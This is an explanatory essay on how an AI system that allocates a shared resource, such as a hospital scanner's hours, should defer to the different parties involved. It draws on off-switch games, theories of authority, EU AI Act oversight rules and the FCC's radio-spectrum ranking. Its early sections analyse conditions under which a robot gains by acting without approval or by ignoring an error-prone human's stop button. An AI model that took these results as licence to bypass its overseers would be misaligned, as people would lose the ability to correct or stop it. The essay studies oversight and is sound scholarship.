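# How AI should defer to people when it manages a shared resource for many parties

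## What changes when an AI system serves many people instead of one?

Automated systems now allocate many scarce resources. Software times green lights at road junctions, sequences aircraft for runways, ranks patients for donated organs and schedules operating theatres. Some of these programs apply fixed rules that people wrote, and others learn from data. In each case, several parties want the same resource, and none of them has the right to command the system alone.

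AI safety researchers have long asked how a machine should behave toward the person it works for. Much of their work concerns *deference*, which means following a person's instruction, accepting their correction, stopping when told to, or asking before acting, even when the system's own calculation favors another choice. Most of the theory starts with one person and one machine. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, called this arrangement "single/single delegation" and warned that focusing only on it can mislead, because a powerful system soon attracts more people who want a share in running it.

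### The people around a shared resource

In a hypothetical hospital, a scanner has 10 free hours tomorrow, and software divides them among three departments. The hospital has agreed on a scale for measuring how much good an hour of scanning does.

| Department | Hours requested | Benefit per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 4 | 9 |
| Cancer | 6 | 6 |
| Orthopaedics | 6 | 3 |

The departments ask for a total of 16 hours, but only 10 are available. Each hour gives a department the same benefit until its request is met, and further hours give it no benefit.

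The departments, which each want a share of the hours, are the *claimants*. The booking desk staff, who run the software from day to day and can intervene, are its *operator*. The hospital's board is the *rule-maker*, the body entitled to decide how to divide the hours. *Affected outsiders*, such as patients of a neighbouring clinic that uses leftover slots, neither claim hours nor run anything, but the division of hours affects them. One person may hold more than one role. A senior radiologist might run the desk on Monday and sit on the board on Tuesday, so it matters which role she is acting in when she tells the system something.

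A fifth word, *principal*, overlaps with these roles. A principal is a person or body that the system acts for and whose instructions it gives weight to. In *Claude's Constitution*, which the AI company Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith distinguish principals from people whose interests the model should weigh but whose instructions it need not follow, such as third parties in a conversation. The clinic's patients belong to the second group, so the system should consider their health, but a call from one of them should not change the timetable.

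LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, uses "principal" more widely, counting developers, users, regulators and affected people as possible principals. He has a good reason, which is that a system can perform almost perfectly, and openly, and still serve one group at the expense of the rest. His example is predictive policing, where the communities that bear most of the effects are least able to get the model corrected. The wide usage helps when asking whose interests a system neglects, but the narrow one is better for asking whom it should obey, since a person can have a strong interest in the scanner and no authority over it.

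Deference also takes different forms. The system can follow an instruction ("give orthopaedics the first two hours"), let people correct or stop what it is doing, or ask somebody to review a proposed timetable before acting on it. Critch and Krueger make a related distinction between instruction and control. Unplugging a machine is in a sense another instruction, but they treat it as a special case because it exists to override all the others.

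A system can be good at one form of deference and bad at another. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude not to undermine properly authorised people who tell it to stop, but they say this is not blind obedience. They want it to ask when a request is truly ambiguous, but they list needless clarifying questions among its possible faults. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how autonomous language-model systems fail, distinguishes a *corrigible* agent, which gives way to legitimate principals, from a *submissive* one, which follows anybody. For example, a submissive scheduler would give the scanner to whichever department called last.

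### Why a machine with one user should defer

The standard model of one person and one machine is the *assistance game*. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a game between a human and a robot. The human knows what she wants, which is represented by a number or set of numbers θ. The robot cannot observe θ and starts with only a probability for each possible value. Both players receive the same payoff, which depends on the true θ, so the robot has to learn what the human wants from what she does.

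Because the human and the robot share the same payoff, the human has a reason to teach the robot what she values. In one of their examples, she values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose her θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. If the robot started out thinking every θ equally likely and assumed she was acting as she would alone, it would conclude that she likes paperclips a good deal more than staples. It would then make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. She does better to make one paperclip and one staple, giving up 0.04 now, provided the robot takes the mixed pair to mean that her θ is near 0.5. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives an exact method for solving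 the game in problems where a single step can settle the robot's uncertainty.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) covers both asking first and accepting a stop in one model. A robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

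In an invented example, a travel assistant is about to rebook its user's flight. The change has a three-in-four chance of being worth 4 to her and a one-in-four chance of being worth −8, because she had arranged to meet somebody on the original plane. Acting at once is worth 3 − 2 = 1 on average. Waiting is worth 3, since she lets the good change through and blocks the bad one. The assistant's score is her benefit, and her use of the switch gives it information it lacks, so keeping the switch working raises its average score by 2. "The Off-Switch Game" proves that, with a rational user, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

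That result holds only if the machine is really uncertain and the user chooses reasonably well. Suppose the traveller presses the wrong button with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth 3 − 5*e*, which falls to 1, the value of acting at once, when she errs two times in five. If she errs more often than that, the assistant serves her better by ignoring her. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It is clear what the car should do and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch within reach.

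For a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve, they give the trade-off as a formula:

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Δ is the gain from waiting over the next best option. The first term multiplies the variance of the robot's beliefs, σ², by a measure of how much more willing the user becomes to allow an action as its true value rises. The second multiplies the size of the expected benefit or harm, |μ|, by the chance that the user overrules the robot's best guess. If the user pressed the switch at random, the first term would be zero and the robot could gain nothing by waiting. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a matching conclusion from a version of the problem closer to machine-learning practice: with an imperfectly rational human, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

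A machine does best when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine so uncertain that it defers about everything is less valuable to its user, and that the loss grows as the machine has more actions to choose from.

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the machine knows, an assumption that matters a great deal for shared resources. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped it in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their main example, an assistant holds a piece of code for deleting files. The user knows which of two versions of the operating system she runs, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. If the assistant always waits for her approval, their average payoff is at most 1. If it runs code for the older version without asking and waits for approval only on code for the newer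 version, they average 1.75. So waiting is not always best, even when the user is perfectly rational. Always deferring is certain to be optimal only when the assistant's information adds nothing to the user's. They also point out that the game ignores the burden of giving feedback. At a busy booking desk, answering the system's requests takes staff time.

### Where the argument stops working

In the scanner example, suppose the head of orthopaedics tells the system to give her department all six hours. Her instruction would be evidence about the system's goal in an assistance game, but here it is evidence about what orthopaedics wants, which is information the system already had.

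Obeying the head of orthopaedics also harms other departments, which the one-person model leaves out. Giving her six hours leaves four for two departments that asked for 10. Each hour moved to orthopaedics gains 3, but loses 6 if it comes from cancer and 9 if it comes from emergency. The traveller who wrongly overrules her assistant is the one who suffers, whereas here the harm falls on other departments' patients. The head of orthopaedics may also be right that her patients need exactly six hours, and the decision can still be bad for the hospital. Similarly, when one claimant presses the stop button, it may show only that the plan is bad for that claimant.

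Some of what claimants say is still useful. If an emergency consultant reports that a patient has worsened overnight and an hour is now worth 12, the system should update the figure for emergency, but the report doesn't give the consultant the right to settle the other two claims. The consultant knows his patient and the software holds all three lists, so neither has all the information. Garber and colleagues study this situation with players who share a payoff, but here the players do not. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, note that each person's signals then serve that person's own interest, so the system cannot simply take them as honest teaching.

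The designer could try to keep the single-user model by treating the hospital as the user. Critch and Krueger allow an institution to count as one stakeholder if it is organised and united enough for an AI system to model it as one person, but they leave open when that holds. It might hold for a board that has voted on a written policy, but it plainly doesn't for three department heads who disagree about tomorrow morning. Critch and Krueger also expect unity to weaken as a system becomes more powerful, because outsiders demand a share of control and the partners who built it discover disagreements they never had reason to discuss.

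Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw this gap in their one-person models. They suggested an extension in which a robot would maximise the collective benefit of a group whose members may have competing objectives, and the off-switch paper left the case of a second human to future work. But maximising collective benefit requires a way to weigh one member's benefit against another's. The system could watch the three departments for years and learn precisely how each one ranks its own possible timetables, but those observations would not determine how much an hour for a cancer patient counts against an hour for a patient with a bad hip. The scanner example makes the designer's job easier by including a scale that settles this, but people had to agree on that scale. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes the choice of whose interests come first as a matter of governance as well as technique.

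The example also assumes that the system knows every request and every benefit. Even so, the three departments cannot all have what they want. In the off-switch game, the machine had reason to defer only because there were things it did not know. A scheduler with complete figures would not have that reason. If it should still follow the board's rule, that must be because the board has the right to make one.

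### Setting the rule, making an exception, stopping the system

People who speak of keeping a human in charge of such a system may have any of three decisions in mind.

*Setting the rule* means deciding how the system will allocate hours based on claims from then on. The rule could be "serve the highest benefit per hour first" or "give each department an equal share." Switching from one to the other shifts hours among all the claimants, including some who have not yet made a request.

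*Making an exception*, or override, keeps the rule but replaces its result in one case. For example, the booking desk moves one hour to orthopaedics because a patient there may have a compressed spinal cord. When the timetable is full, someone else always loses that hour, and they are usually not present when the decision is made.

*Stopping the system* halts it or returns it to a safe default, without directing the resource to anyone. For example, the desk staff see that the software has booked the same hour twice, so they shut it off and go back to the paper list. But if there is no paper list and the scanner stands idle, all three departments lose, so someone has to choose the default before it is needed.

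The EU AI Act separates the power to make an exception from the power to stop the system. Its article on human oversight, in the text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output "in any particular situation". Another item covers interrupting the system through a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Both powers belong to the assigned overseers, who in the scanner example would be the booking desk, not the departments. The article's list of oversight powers does not cover who may rewrite the allocation rule.

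These duties apply to some systems that allocate scarce resources. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page classes AI safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity as high-risk. A program that allocates green-light time only to shorten queues may not count as a safety component. The Act's list of high-risk uses, in Statewatch's *Annex I*, also includes systems that set priorities for dispatching emergency services or for emergency patient triage. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, legislators have postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for one group of systems and to August 2028 for another.

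Confusing an exception with a rule is especially harmful in a system that learns. An assistance-game robot treats what people do as evidence of what they want. The desk might give orthopaedics an extra hour on several mornings, each time for a reason the software never records. A scheduler that learns this way would raise its estimate of the value of orthopaedic hours and begin to allot more of them unprompted. The hospital would then have a new rule that its board never decided on. A scheduler with fixed rules does not drift in this way, because exceptions don't change its rules.

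## Who is owed deference, and on which decisions?

Suppose the hospital's board has adopted the rule "serve the highest benefit per hour first." Emergency then gets its four hours, cancer gets its six, and orthopaedics gets none. Before the scanner opens, four people send instructions to the software.

| Person | Instruction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Head of orthopaedics | Give orthopaedics two hours | Two of her patients have waited longer than anyone else |
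| Scheduling manager | Close after nine hours | A radiographer is ill and nobody can cover the last hour |
| Duty emergency doctor | Give emergency a fifth hour | A patient arrived overnight, and scanning him would be worth 12 |
| Waiting cancer patient | Keep my two o'clock slot | The hospital has already cancelled her scan twice |

If the software obeyed the first three, the cancer department would drop from six hours to two, and the waiting patient would probably lose her slot. The cancer department has sent no message. Software that obeys everyone who writes to it will favor the people who happen to write, so it needs some way to decide whose instructions to follow.

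### The owner or the operator

The simplest answer is that the AI should obey whoever owns or runs the system. When something goes wrong, those people have to explain it to patients and regulators, and it is unfair to hold them responsible for a machine they cannot direct. This is also easy to apply, since software can check who has logged in.

The psychologist Miller (2022), in *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, asked whether an "aligned" AI should serve its buyer, its most frequent user or the people it affects most. One reader replied that for now it is "totally fine" to align an AI that runs traffic lights with its buyer, and that the real worry is far more powerful systems. But traffic lights are an awkward example for this view, because whoever sets them divides green time among drivers who didn't buy the system.

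An AI's owner and its operators can also want different things. Miller imagines an AI that gives tactical advice to an army platoon. The procurement office wants victory with few avoidable casualties, but it isn't on the battlefield, so the system learns from the lieutenant and the sergeants. They have careers and families, and differ in how much risk they will accept. Thousands of nearby civilians have no part in teaching the system.

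The hospital's scheduling manager answers for staffing. She would take the blame if the scanner ran without a radiographer, so she should be able to close it. But nobody will blame her if doctors find a tumor a month late, and if she also divided the scanner's hours, she would have a reason to prefer whichever timetable was easiest to staff. Her accountability is a good reason to let her control what she answers for, but not to let her divide the hours.

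### The holder of legal authority

Another reader of Miller's essay proposed that an AI obey "the relevant human authority," within the limits of international human rights law. He did not expect this to capture the best values, since people disagree about what those are, but he thought it would be enough to rule out horrible results. Another advantage is that people can usually tell who holds legal authority before a dispute starts. A board with legal powers can act while its departments are still arguing, and those who lose know where to complain.

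A third reader objected that governments follow human rights law so loosely that a machine that followed it rigidly would be a drastic change. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, raises the more basic problem that governing a territory does not in itself give anyone the right to determine how people use AI there. The law can also leave questions open. A statute might make the board responsible for the scanner without specifying whether a serious illness counts for more than a long wait.

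One of the best-known accounts of what justifies a legal power is the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority, which *The Problem of Authority* (Raz, 2006) revises and defends. Its main condition, the *normal justification thesis*, is that a person must conform better to the reasons that already apply to her if she intends to be guided by the authority's commands than if she relies on her own judgment.

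This test requires that the departments do better, by their own reasons, when they follow the board. The board's legal status is not enough. The head of orthopaedics has reasons to help her patients and not to take a scan from somebody who needs it more. If both count, she probably does better by following the board, which can see all three lists. If only the first counts, she does better by lobbying for more scanner hours. We can't use this test to decide whether she should defer until we know which reasons apply to her, and that is part of what the departments disagree about.

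### The expert on the spot

Raz's test seems made for the duty emergency doctor. She has examined the new patient, and the software has a file from last night.

Raz holds that an authority's directive should replace the follower's own judgment on the matter. To see why, suppose a doctor judges correctly whether a patient is urgent in 90 cases out of 100, and triage software in 70. If the software followed her only when it agreed, it would be right 70 times, the same as without her, whereas always following her would make it right 90 times.

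*Against Deference to Authority* argues that full replacement goes too far. It finds that a habit of automatically obeying the state, unless there are strong reasons not to, is likely to lead to better outcomes. The same reasoning applies to the hospital software. Suppose four of the doctor's ten mistakes involve patients who have already gone home, which the software can see from the discharge records. If it follows her except in those cases, it is right 94 times out of 100.

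The doctor knows only about her own patient, though, and other people have to be able to tell that she is reliable. Raz's theory requires that people can form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* criticizes the theory because of that requirement. The hospital could compare the doctor's past ratings with what the scans later showed, but that takes months of records, and a doctor who knows that high ratings win hours has a reason to rate her patients highly.

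Even a doctor with a perfect record might lack the right to give orders. In *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority*, Hershovitz argues that Raz's test does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. *The Limits of Razian Authority* summarizes his objection as being that a rational and expert dictator could pass the test. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the underlying mistake of inferring that someone may give orders because she knows better.

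This objection matters more when a machine is involved. If the scheduling software learned to divide scanner hours better than any board could, Raz's main condition alone would give the departments and the board a reason to defer to it. Anyone who thinks the board should still set the rule needs a different justification.

### Everyone affected

Democratic theories offer one answer. According to the *all-affected principle*, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that people disagree about what justice requires and their own interests tend to shape their views of it, so only an equal say treats them publicly as equals. Gabriel lists further reasons for voting: groups may decide better than individuals (a point he credits to Estlund), more people live under rules they have endorsed, and their endorsement makes the rules binding in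 a way that a good argument alone would not.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, apply this idea to AI, mostly to language models that companies train on human ratings. They start from a "stakeholder population," the people whom a system will affect and whose preferences it should ideally take into account. Developers can rarely ask everyone, so the researchers suggest drawing a representative sample, as organizers of citizens' assemblies do, or letting stakeholders elect representatives or pass their say to someone they trust. Small children and unconscious patients in an emergency department would need others to speak for them.

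It is hard to say who belongs on the list. If the board's rule releases leftover hours to the neighbouring clinic, every timetable affects the clinic's patients, but if the rule keeps those hours inside the hospital, the timetable makes no difference to them. The political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out that this problem is circular, because who is affected depends on what is decided, so nobody can list the voters until the vote is over. One solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. For the scanner, that would include patients' families, next year's patients and the taxpayers who fund the hospital, far too many people to consult about one day's bookings.

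Another question is whether everyone should have an equal say. Suppose each requested hour is one patient's scan, and 4 emergency patients, 6 cancer patients and 6 orthopaedic patients vote on how to divide the 10 hours. Any two groups together have at least 10 of the 16 votes, which is a majority. The cancer and orthopaedic patients could vote to give cancer 6 hours and orthopaedics 4, leaving none for emergency. The scans would then be worth 48 in total, compared with 72 under the board's rule.

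Giving people votes in proportion to their stake would not stop the same alliance from shutting out the emergency patients. If each patient's vote is weighted by how much she benefits from her scan, the emergency patients have 36 votes, the cancer patients 36 and the orthopaedic patients 18. The emergency patients' share rises from 25% to 40%, but any two groups still have a majority.

Weighting by stake also violates the social choice principle of *anonymity*, under which the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. Conitzer and colleagues note that AI developers might have grounds for giving up anonymity, for example because some of the people rating a model's answers are more experienced. They leave open whether the norms of democratic voting should apply to AI at all. Someone would also have to measure the stakes, which raises the problem of where the weights come from.

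The waiting patient gets little from either scheme. She has one of 16 votes, and whoever counts them doesn't have to consider that the hospital has cancelled her scan twice.

### A published rule that nobody can override by rank

Some of this trouble arises because people vote on tomorrow's hours already knowing which list they are on. They could instead vote on a standing rule before they know. The philosopher John Rawls proposed an extreme version of this idea, the *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their place in society or their moral beliefs. Gabriel asks what principles people would choose for AI behind this veil.

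A person who might turn out to be any of the 16 scanner patients can expect a benefit of 4.5 under the rule that puts the highest benefit first, and 3.75 if the three departments get equal shares. But under the first rule she also has a six-in-sixteen chance of being an orthopaedic patient, who gets nothing tomorrow or on any other day with similar requests. Gabriel tentatively suggests that people behind the veil might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose, and might want chances for human control. They could keep the first rule but guarantee each department one hour, which would lower the total benefit from 72 to 69.

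Gabriel, following Rawls, thinks reasonable people will go on holding different values. Even someone who discovered the true moral theory couldn't convince everyone of it by evidence and reason, and building it into a powerful machine would impose it on the people who rejected it. So designers should look for a fair way to select principles, which different people can accept for different reasons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of research on combining human judgments, also treats alignment as finding fair principles for incorporating the values people actually hold.

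On this view, none of the four people in the hospital has a right to command the scheduler. They can supply facts and propose amendments, but the scheduler follows the rule, which everyone can read in advance and check the timetable against.

But rules need interpreting. Gabriel cites a study of 84 AI ethics documents that converge on principles such as "justice and fairness" but differ on what the words mean and how to apply them. If the board had written "urgent patients first," the emergency doctor would quote it to support her overnight patient, and the head of orthopaedics would reply that a year in pain makes a patient urgent too. Whoever decides what the rule means holds some of the power that it was supposed to take away from individuals.

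People can also ask what gives the board the right to make rules. Raz considers the objection that political authority needs a special bond between the governors and the governed, which might come from consent or from belonging to the same community. The hospital's staff arguably consented to the board's authority when they took their jobs, but the clinic's patients never did. Electing the board would help, but somebody would have to decide who votes and how, and Gabriel concedes that such questions can go on without end.

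Gabriel sees a partial remedy in a proposal by another researcher, Prasad, to sort decisions into tiers. Officials can settle low-level rules alone, while a system's basic goals need stronger endorsement, such as a vote. In the hospital, the scheduling manager might set the length of a slot. The board, perhaps with patients' representatives present, would decide how to weigh illness against waiting time. Gabriel also warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, because earlier generations accepted serious injustices. The board should therefore be able to change its rule.

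### Dividing authority by subject

The arguments for deferring to the manager, the doctor and the board support control over different things, so a hospital can give each of them the final say on one subject.

| Question | Who decides | Why |
|---|---|---|
| How many hours can the scanner run? | Scheduling manager | She answers for the staff |
| How ill is this patient? | The treating doctor | She has examined the patient |
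| How much does illness count against waiting time? | The board | It is responsible to all departments |
| Will this patient have the scan? | The patient | The choice concerns her own body |

Raz's theory fits this arrangement, because somebody can pass his test on one subject and fail it on another. *The Limits of Razian Authority* defends him on this point against critics who say he sets no limits on what an authority may decide. AI companies' written rules for language models also give the company, its business customers and users a say over different matters.

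With authority divided in this way, the software can answer all four messages. It accepts the manager's limit of nine hours. It records the emergency doctor's figure of 12, and the board's rule then gives her patient the fifth hour. The head of orthopaedics has raised a question about the weight of waiting time, and the software passes that question to the board. If she had reported that one of her patients was losing feeling in his legs, the software should have accepted her report, just as it accepted the emergency doctor's.

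Emergency now has five hours and cancer has four. The total benefit is 12 + 36 + 24 = 72, the same as before, though the scanner runs for an hour less.

Two cancer patients must wait, and the board's rule does not determine which, because every cancer scan counts for 6. The cancer department is the natural body to choose, because it knows its patients and no other department loses by its choice. The waiting patient should take her complaint about the two cancellations to that department. She can also decline the scan, and the software should accept her decision at once.

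### Where the areas overlap

The table works as long as each dispute falls under one heading, but some fall under two. Suppose the only radiographer free for the last three hours is qualified to scan only limbs. The manager's staff rota would then give those hours to orthopaedics, although the board never changed its rule. This is both a staffing decision, which is the manager's to make, and a decision about dividing scanner time, which belongs to the board.

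Clinical urgency is also hard to separate from weights. When the emergency doctor says that a scan is worth 12, she is reporting a medical finding and judging how much it matters. If doctors can enter any number, they take over part of the board's job. The board could instead ask them to report only symptoms and test results, and use its own table to convert these into numbers. But no table covers every condition, so a doctor with an unusual patient would still have to choose a number.

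Hospitals could handle overlaps in several ways, all with drawbacks. They could rank the areas, so that a safety limit on staffing always overrides a clinical request. They could require both people to agree, but then each has a veto, and the existing timetable stays in place whenever they disagree. Or they could send the dispute to a third person, which takes time that an emergency patient may not have.

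The theories don't determine which of these options is right. Raz's test favors the manager on the rota and the doctor on the patient, but the dispute is about how much one should yield to the other, and neither is an expert on that. Someone who believes in fair process would want the board to have decided beforehand who settles overlaps. That is sensible, but somebody must still decide which heading a new case falls under, and that person can often determine the outcome. Miller's example of a household robot raises another difficulty, because one family member is a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease who might begin with full authority over her own affairs and gradually lose it. The robot would need to know who may decide when she has lost it.

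### A regulator's ranking in practice

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the order of priority among users of the Citizens Broadband Radio Service, a shared band of radio frequencies in the United States between 3550 and 3700 megahertz. The FCC created the service in 2015, and commercial use began in 2020. Private companies run programs called *spectrum access systems*, which tell each transmitter which frequencies and how much power it may use. The programs apply the FCC's order of priority as a fixed rule.

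eCFR's *Citizens Broadband Radio Service* (2015) contains the regulations, here as they stood on 16 June 2026. Incumbents come first, among them federal users such as naval radar and certain satellite ground stations. Holders of *priority access licences* come next. Everyone else may use the band for general access, without a licence of their own, provided that they do not interfere with the higher ranks.

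Spectrum access systems can give way to the Navy without requiring it to file a request or reveal its plans. When a radar starts up, sensors detect the signal and alert the systems. Within 300 seconds, each system must confirm that the transmitters that could interfere with the radar have stopped or moved to a free frequency. A transmitter must carry out an instruction from its system within 60 seconds. The sensors must belong to a non-government body, and they may not connect to sensitive military databases or store information about the movement of federal systems.

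A priority licence covers a 10 MHz channel in one county for 10 years. The FCC issues at most seven per county and auctions them when applicants compete. No holder may have more than four in one county. A licence protects only the area around transmitters that are in use. A transmitter that doesn't contact its system for seven days no longer counts as in use, and general users can then use the channel there. They can also use frequencies that no licence covers. Seven licences take up 70 of the 150 MHz, so at least 80 MHz remain for general use when no incumbent needs them.

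Authority in the band is divided by subject as well as by rank. The FCC sets the order of priority, and the Navy decides when to switch on its radar. The companies assign channels, which they must do without discrimination, and they must all calculate licence holders' protected areas in the same way. A licence holder may ask for a particular channel but has no guarantee of getting it. Claimants can waive their own protection but not anyone else's. For example, a satellite station can agree to accept more interference from a particular transmitter, and a company then enforces the agreement. The President can order transmitters in the band to stop, and the companies must pass the order on "as soon as technically possible." Such an order does not give the frequencies to anyone else.

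Strict ranking is far more convenient than the scanner rule because nobody has to work out how many minutes of a factory's wireless network are worth a minute of radar. But a small gain for the top-ranked user can cause a large loss for those at the bottom, since a routine radar test clears other users off the band just as a military emergency does.

Most users are in the lowest tier, general access. Keller and Heckman's *Communications and Technology Alert* (2026) reports more than 440,000 transmitters in the band on 1 May 2026. Neenan's *Citizens Broadband Radio Users Depend on Free Tier, New America Says* (2026) reports an analysis of one company's data, which found that 96.3% of radios used general access in July. Ranks don't settle disputes among these users, who have no protection from one another. Under the eCFR text, operators of the more powerful transmitters are expected to cooperate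 and reach "mutually satisfactory arrangements."

The companies that assign frequencies have some discretion, and there will soon be fewer of these companies. Neenan (2026), in *CBRS Users Should Plan Early for a Spectrum Manager Switch, Federated Says*, reports that Federated Wireless had about 85% of the market in June 2026 and that Google will stop managing the band on 10 June 2027. Telecompaper's *Federated Wireless taps physical AI to maximise CBRS spectrum efficiencies* describes Federated's plan to use AI models of radio conditions to help allocate capacity. If such a model decided which requests would cause interference, its errors could keep a user off the air even if the official ranks stayed the same.

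Those ranks are open to revision. The FCC (2024) proposed changes to the band's rules in August 2024 and has asked whether to allow higher power. Broadband Breakfast's *CBRS Proponents Reiterate Opposition to Higher Power* (2026) reported that users of the band were still campaigning against higher power in May 2026. They also oppose auctioning any part of the band, which remains possible because a 2025 budget law ordered the sale of 800 MHz of spectrum and did not exempt this band. The companies that run the software cannot decide either question.

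## How can conflicting claims be combined into one allocation?

The board has the right to set the rule, but it still has to choose one. Economists and philosophers have studied several, including "serve the highest benefit per hour first," and the same three departments would get very different allocations under the others.

Let *H* be the hours available (10), *dᵢ* the hours that department *i* requests, *bᵢ* its benefit per hour and *xᵢ* the hours it receives. The department's benefit is *bᵢxᵢ* as long as it receives no more than it requested.

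### Six rules for the same ten hours

*Greatest total benefit*, the board's present rule, allocates hours to maximise Σ*bᵢxᵢ*. It gives emergency 4 hours, cancer 6 and orthopaedics 0, for a total benefit of 72.

*Proportional shares* follow the size of the requests: *xᵢ* = *H* · *dᵢ* / Σ*dⱼ*. The scanner can meet 10 of the 16 requested hours, so every department gets 62.5% of what it asked for. Emergency gets 2.5 hours and the others get 3.75 each, for a total benefit of 56.25.

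*Equal hours* gives everyone the same amount up to their request, so *xᵢ* = min(*dᵢ*, λ), where λ is set to make the hours add up to *H*. Here each department gets 3.33 hours and the total is 60. If emergency had asked for only two hours, it would get two and the others four each.

*Equal benefit* sets *bᵢxᵢ* to the same value for everyone. Each department gets a benefit of about 16.4, which requires 1.82 hours for emergency, 2.73 for cancer and 5.45 for orthopaedics. The total falls to 49.1 because the department that gains least from each hour gets the most hours. Exact equality can also waste time. If orthopaedics wanted only three hours, its benefit could not exceed 9, and limiting the others to 9 would leave the scanner idle for four and a half hours. The *egalitarian* rule avoids this by making the smallest benefit as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. With the original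 figures, it produces the same timetable as equal benefit.

*Greatest product* multiplies the departments' benefits instead of adding them, and chooses the allocation with the largest result. It is also called Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash, who published a theory of bargaining in 1950. In the scanner example the product is 9*x*₁ · 6*x*₂ · 3*x*₃ = 162 · *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, which is largest when each department gets 3.33 hours. The product is then 30 × 20 × 10 = 6,000. Under the board's present rule it is zero, because orthopaedics gets nothing.

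*Strict priority* puts the departments in a fixed order and lets each take the hours it wants from those left: *x*₁ = min(*d*₁, *H*), then *x*₂ = min(*d*₂, *H* − *x*₁), and so on. The Federal Communications Commission's ranking of radio users works roughly this way. If emergency comes first and cancer second, the result is again 4, 6 and 0. The reverse order gives orthopaedics six hours, cancer four and emergency none, for a total of 42.

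| Rule | Emergency | Cancer | Orthopaedics | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72 |
| Strict priority (emergency, cancer, orthopaedics) | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72 |
| Equal hours | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 60 |
| Greatest product | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 60 |
| Proportional shares | 2.5 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 56.25 |
| Equal benefit | 1.82 | 2.73 | 5.45 | 49.1 |

Some of these rules agree only because of the figures in the example. If an orthopaedic hour became worth 12, the greatest-total rule would give orthopaedics all six of its hours, while strict priority would still give it none. If orthopaedics instead got no benefit from its first hour because it had to fit special equipment, the greatest-product rule would give it four hours and the others three each, while equal hours would still give each 3.33.

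### Comparing one department's benefit with another's

The greatest-total rule compares gains using the board's scale, on which an emergency hour is worth three orthopaedic hours. Equal benefit requires comparing levels of benefit instead, so the board must be able to judge whether two departments are equally well served.

If orthopaedics used a scale on which every figure was 10 times as large, it would report a benefit of 30 per hour instead of 3. The greatest-total rule would then give it six hours and leave cancer with none. The equal-benefit rule would cut its share from 5.45 hours to 1.07, because it would seem to need far less time to reach the same benefit. The same change of units helps a department under one rule and hurts it under the other, so the two rules also give departments different reasons to misreport.

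The greatest-product rule would not change the timetable, since the larger figure only multiplies every possible product by 10. Each department can keep its own scale, provided that the scale has a meaningful zero and shows how much more the department values one amount than another. This is a strong advantage when departments cannot agree on a common measure. But the timetable would also stay the same if an orthopaedic hour truly became 10 times as valuable, so the rule does not account for real differences in need.

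Equal hours and proportional shares count hours rather than compare benefits, so an hour that finds a tumor counts as much as one that confirms a sprain. Strict priority requires comparing benefits only once, when the rule-maker sets the order.

Fickinger and colleagues model one robot with many principals. They give the sum and the minimum of the principals' utilities as examples of what the robot might maximise, and then work with the sum. The sum simplifies the mathematics, but a hospital that used it would have to justify it to departments that might receive less as a result, such as orthopaedics.

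### What Harsanyi's theorem leaves open

A board that likes the greatest-total rule but worries about orthopaedics could give each department a weight *wᵢ* and maximise Σ*wᵢbᵢxᵢ*. The economist John Harsanyi argued for this form, and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) states a version of his theorem for a machine that acts for several principals. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy would make one principal better off without making another worse off. If the principals have the same beliefs about the world, a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises some fixed weighted sum of their benefits.

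Adding up weighted benefits rules out very little for a single day, because the theorem doesn't specify the weights. Every timetable in the table uses all 10 hours and gives no department more than it requested, so every one is Pareto-optimal and maximises a weighted sum for some choice of weights. With weights of 1 for emergency, 1.5 for cancer and 3 for orthopaedics, an hour is worth 9 in every department, so all the timetables tie.

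Weights are also a clumsy way to reach a compromise. If emergency and cancer each have a weight of 1, orthopaedics gets no hours at a weight of 1.9. At 2.1, it gets all six of its hours and cancer gets none. The board can't get a timetable in between by adjusting the weights, unless each extra hour is worth less to a department than the one before.

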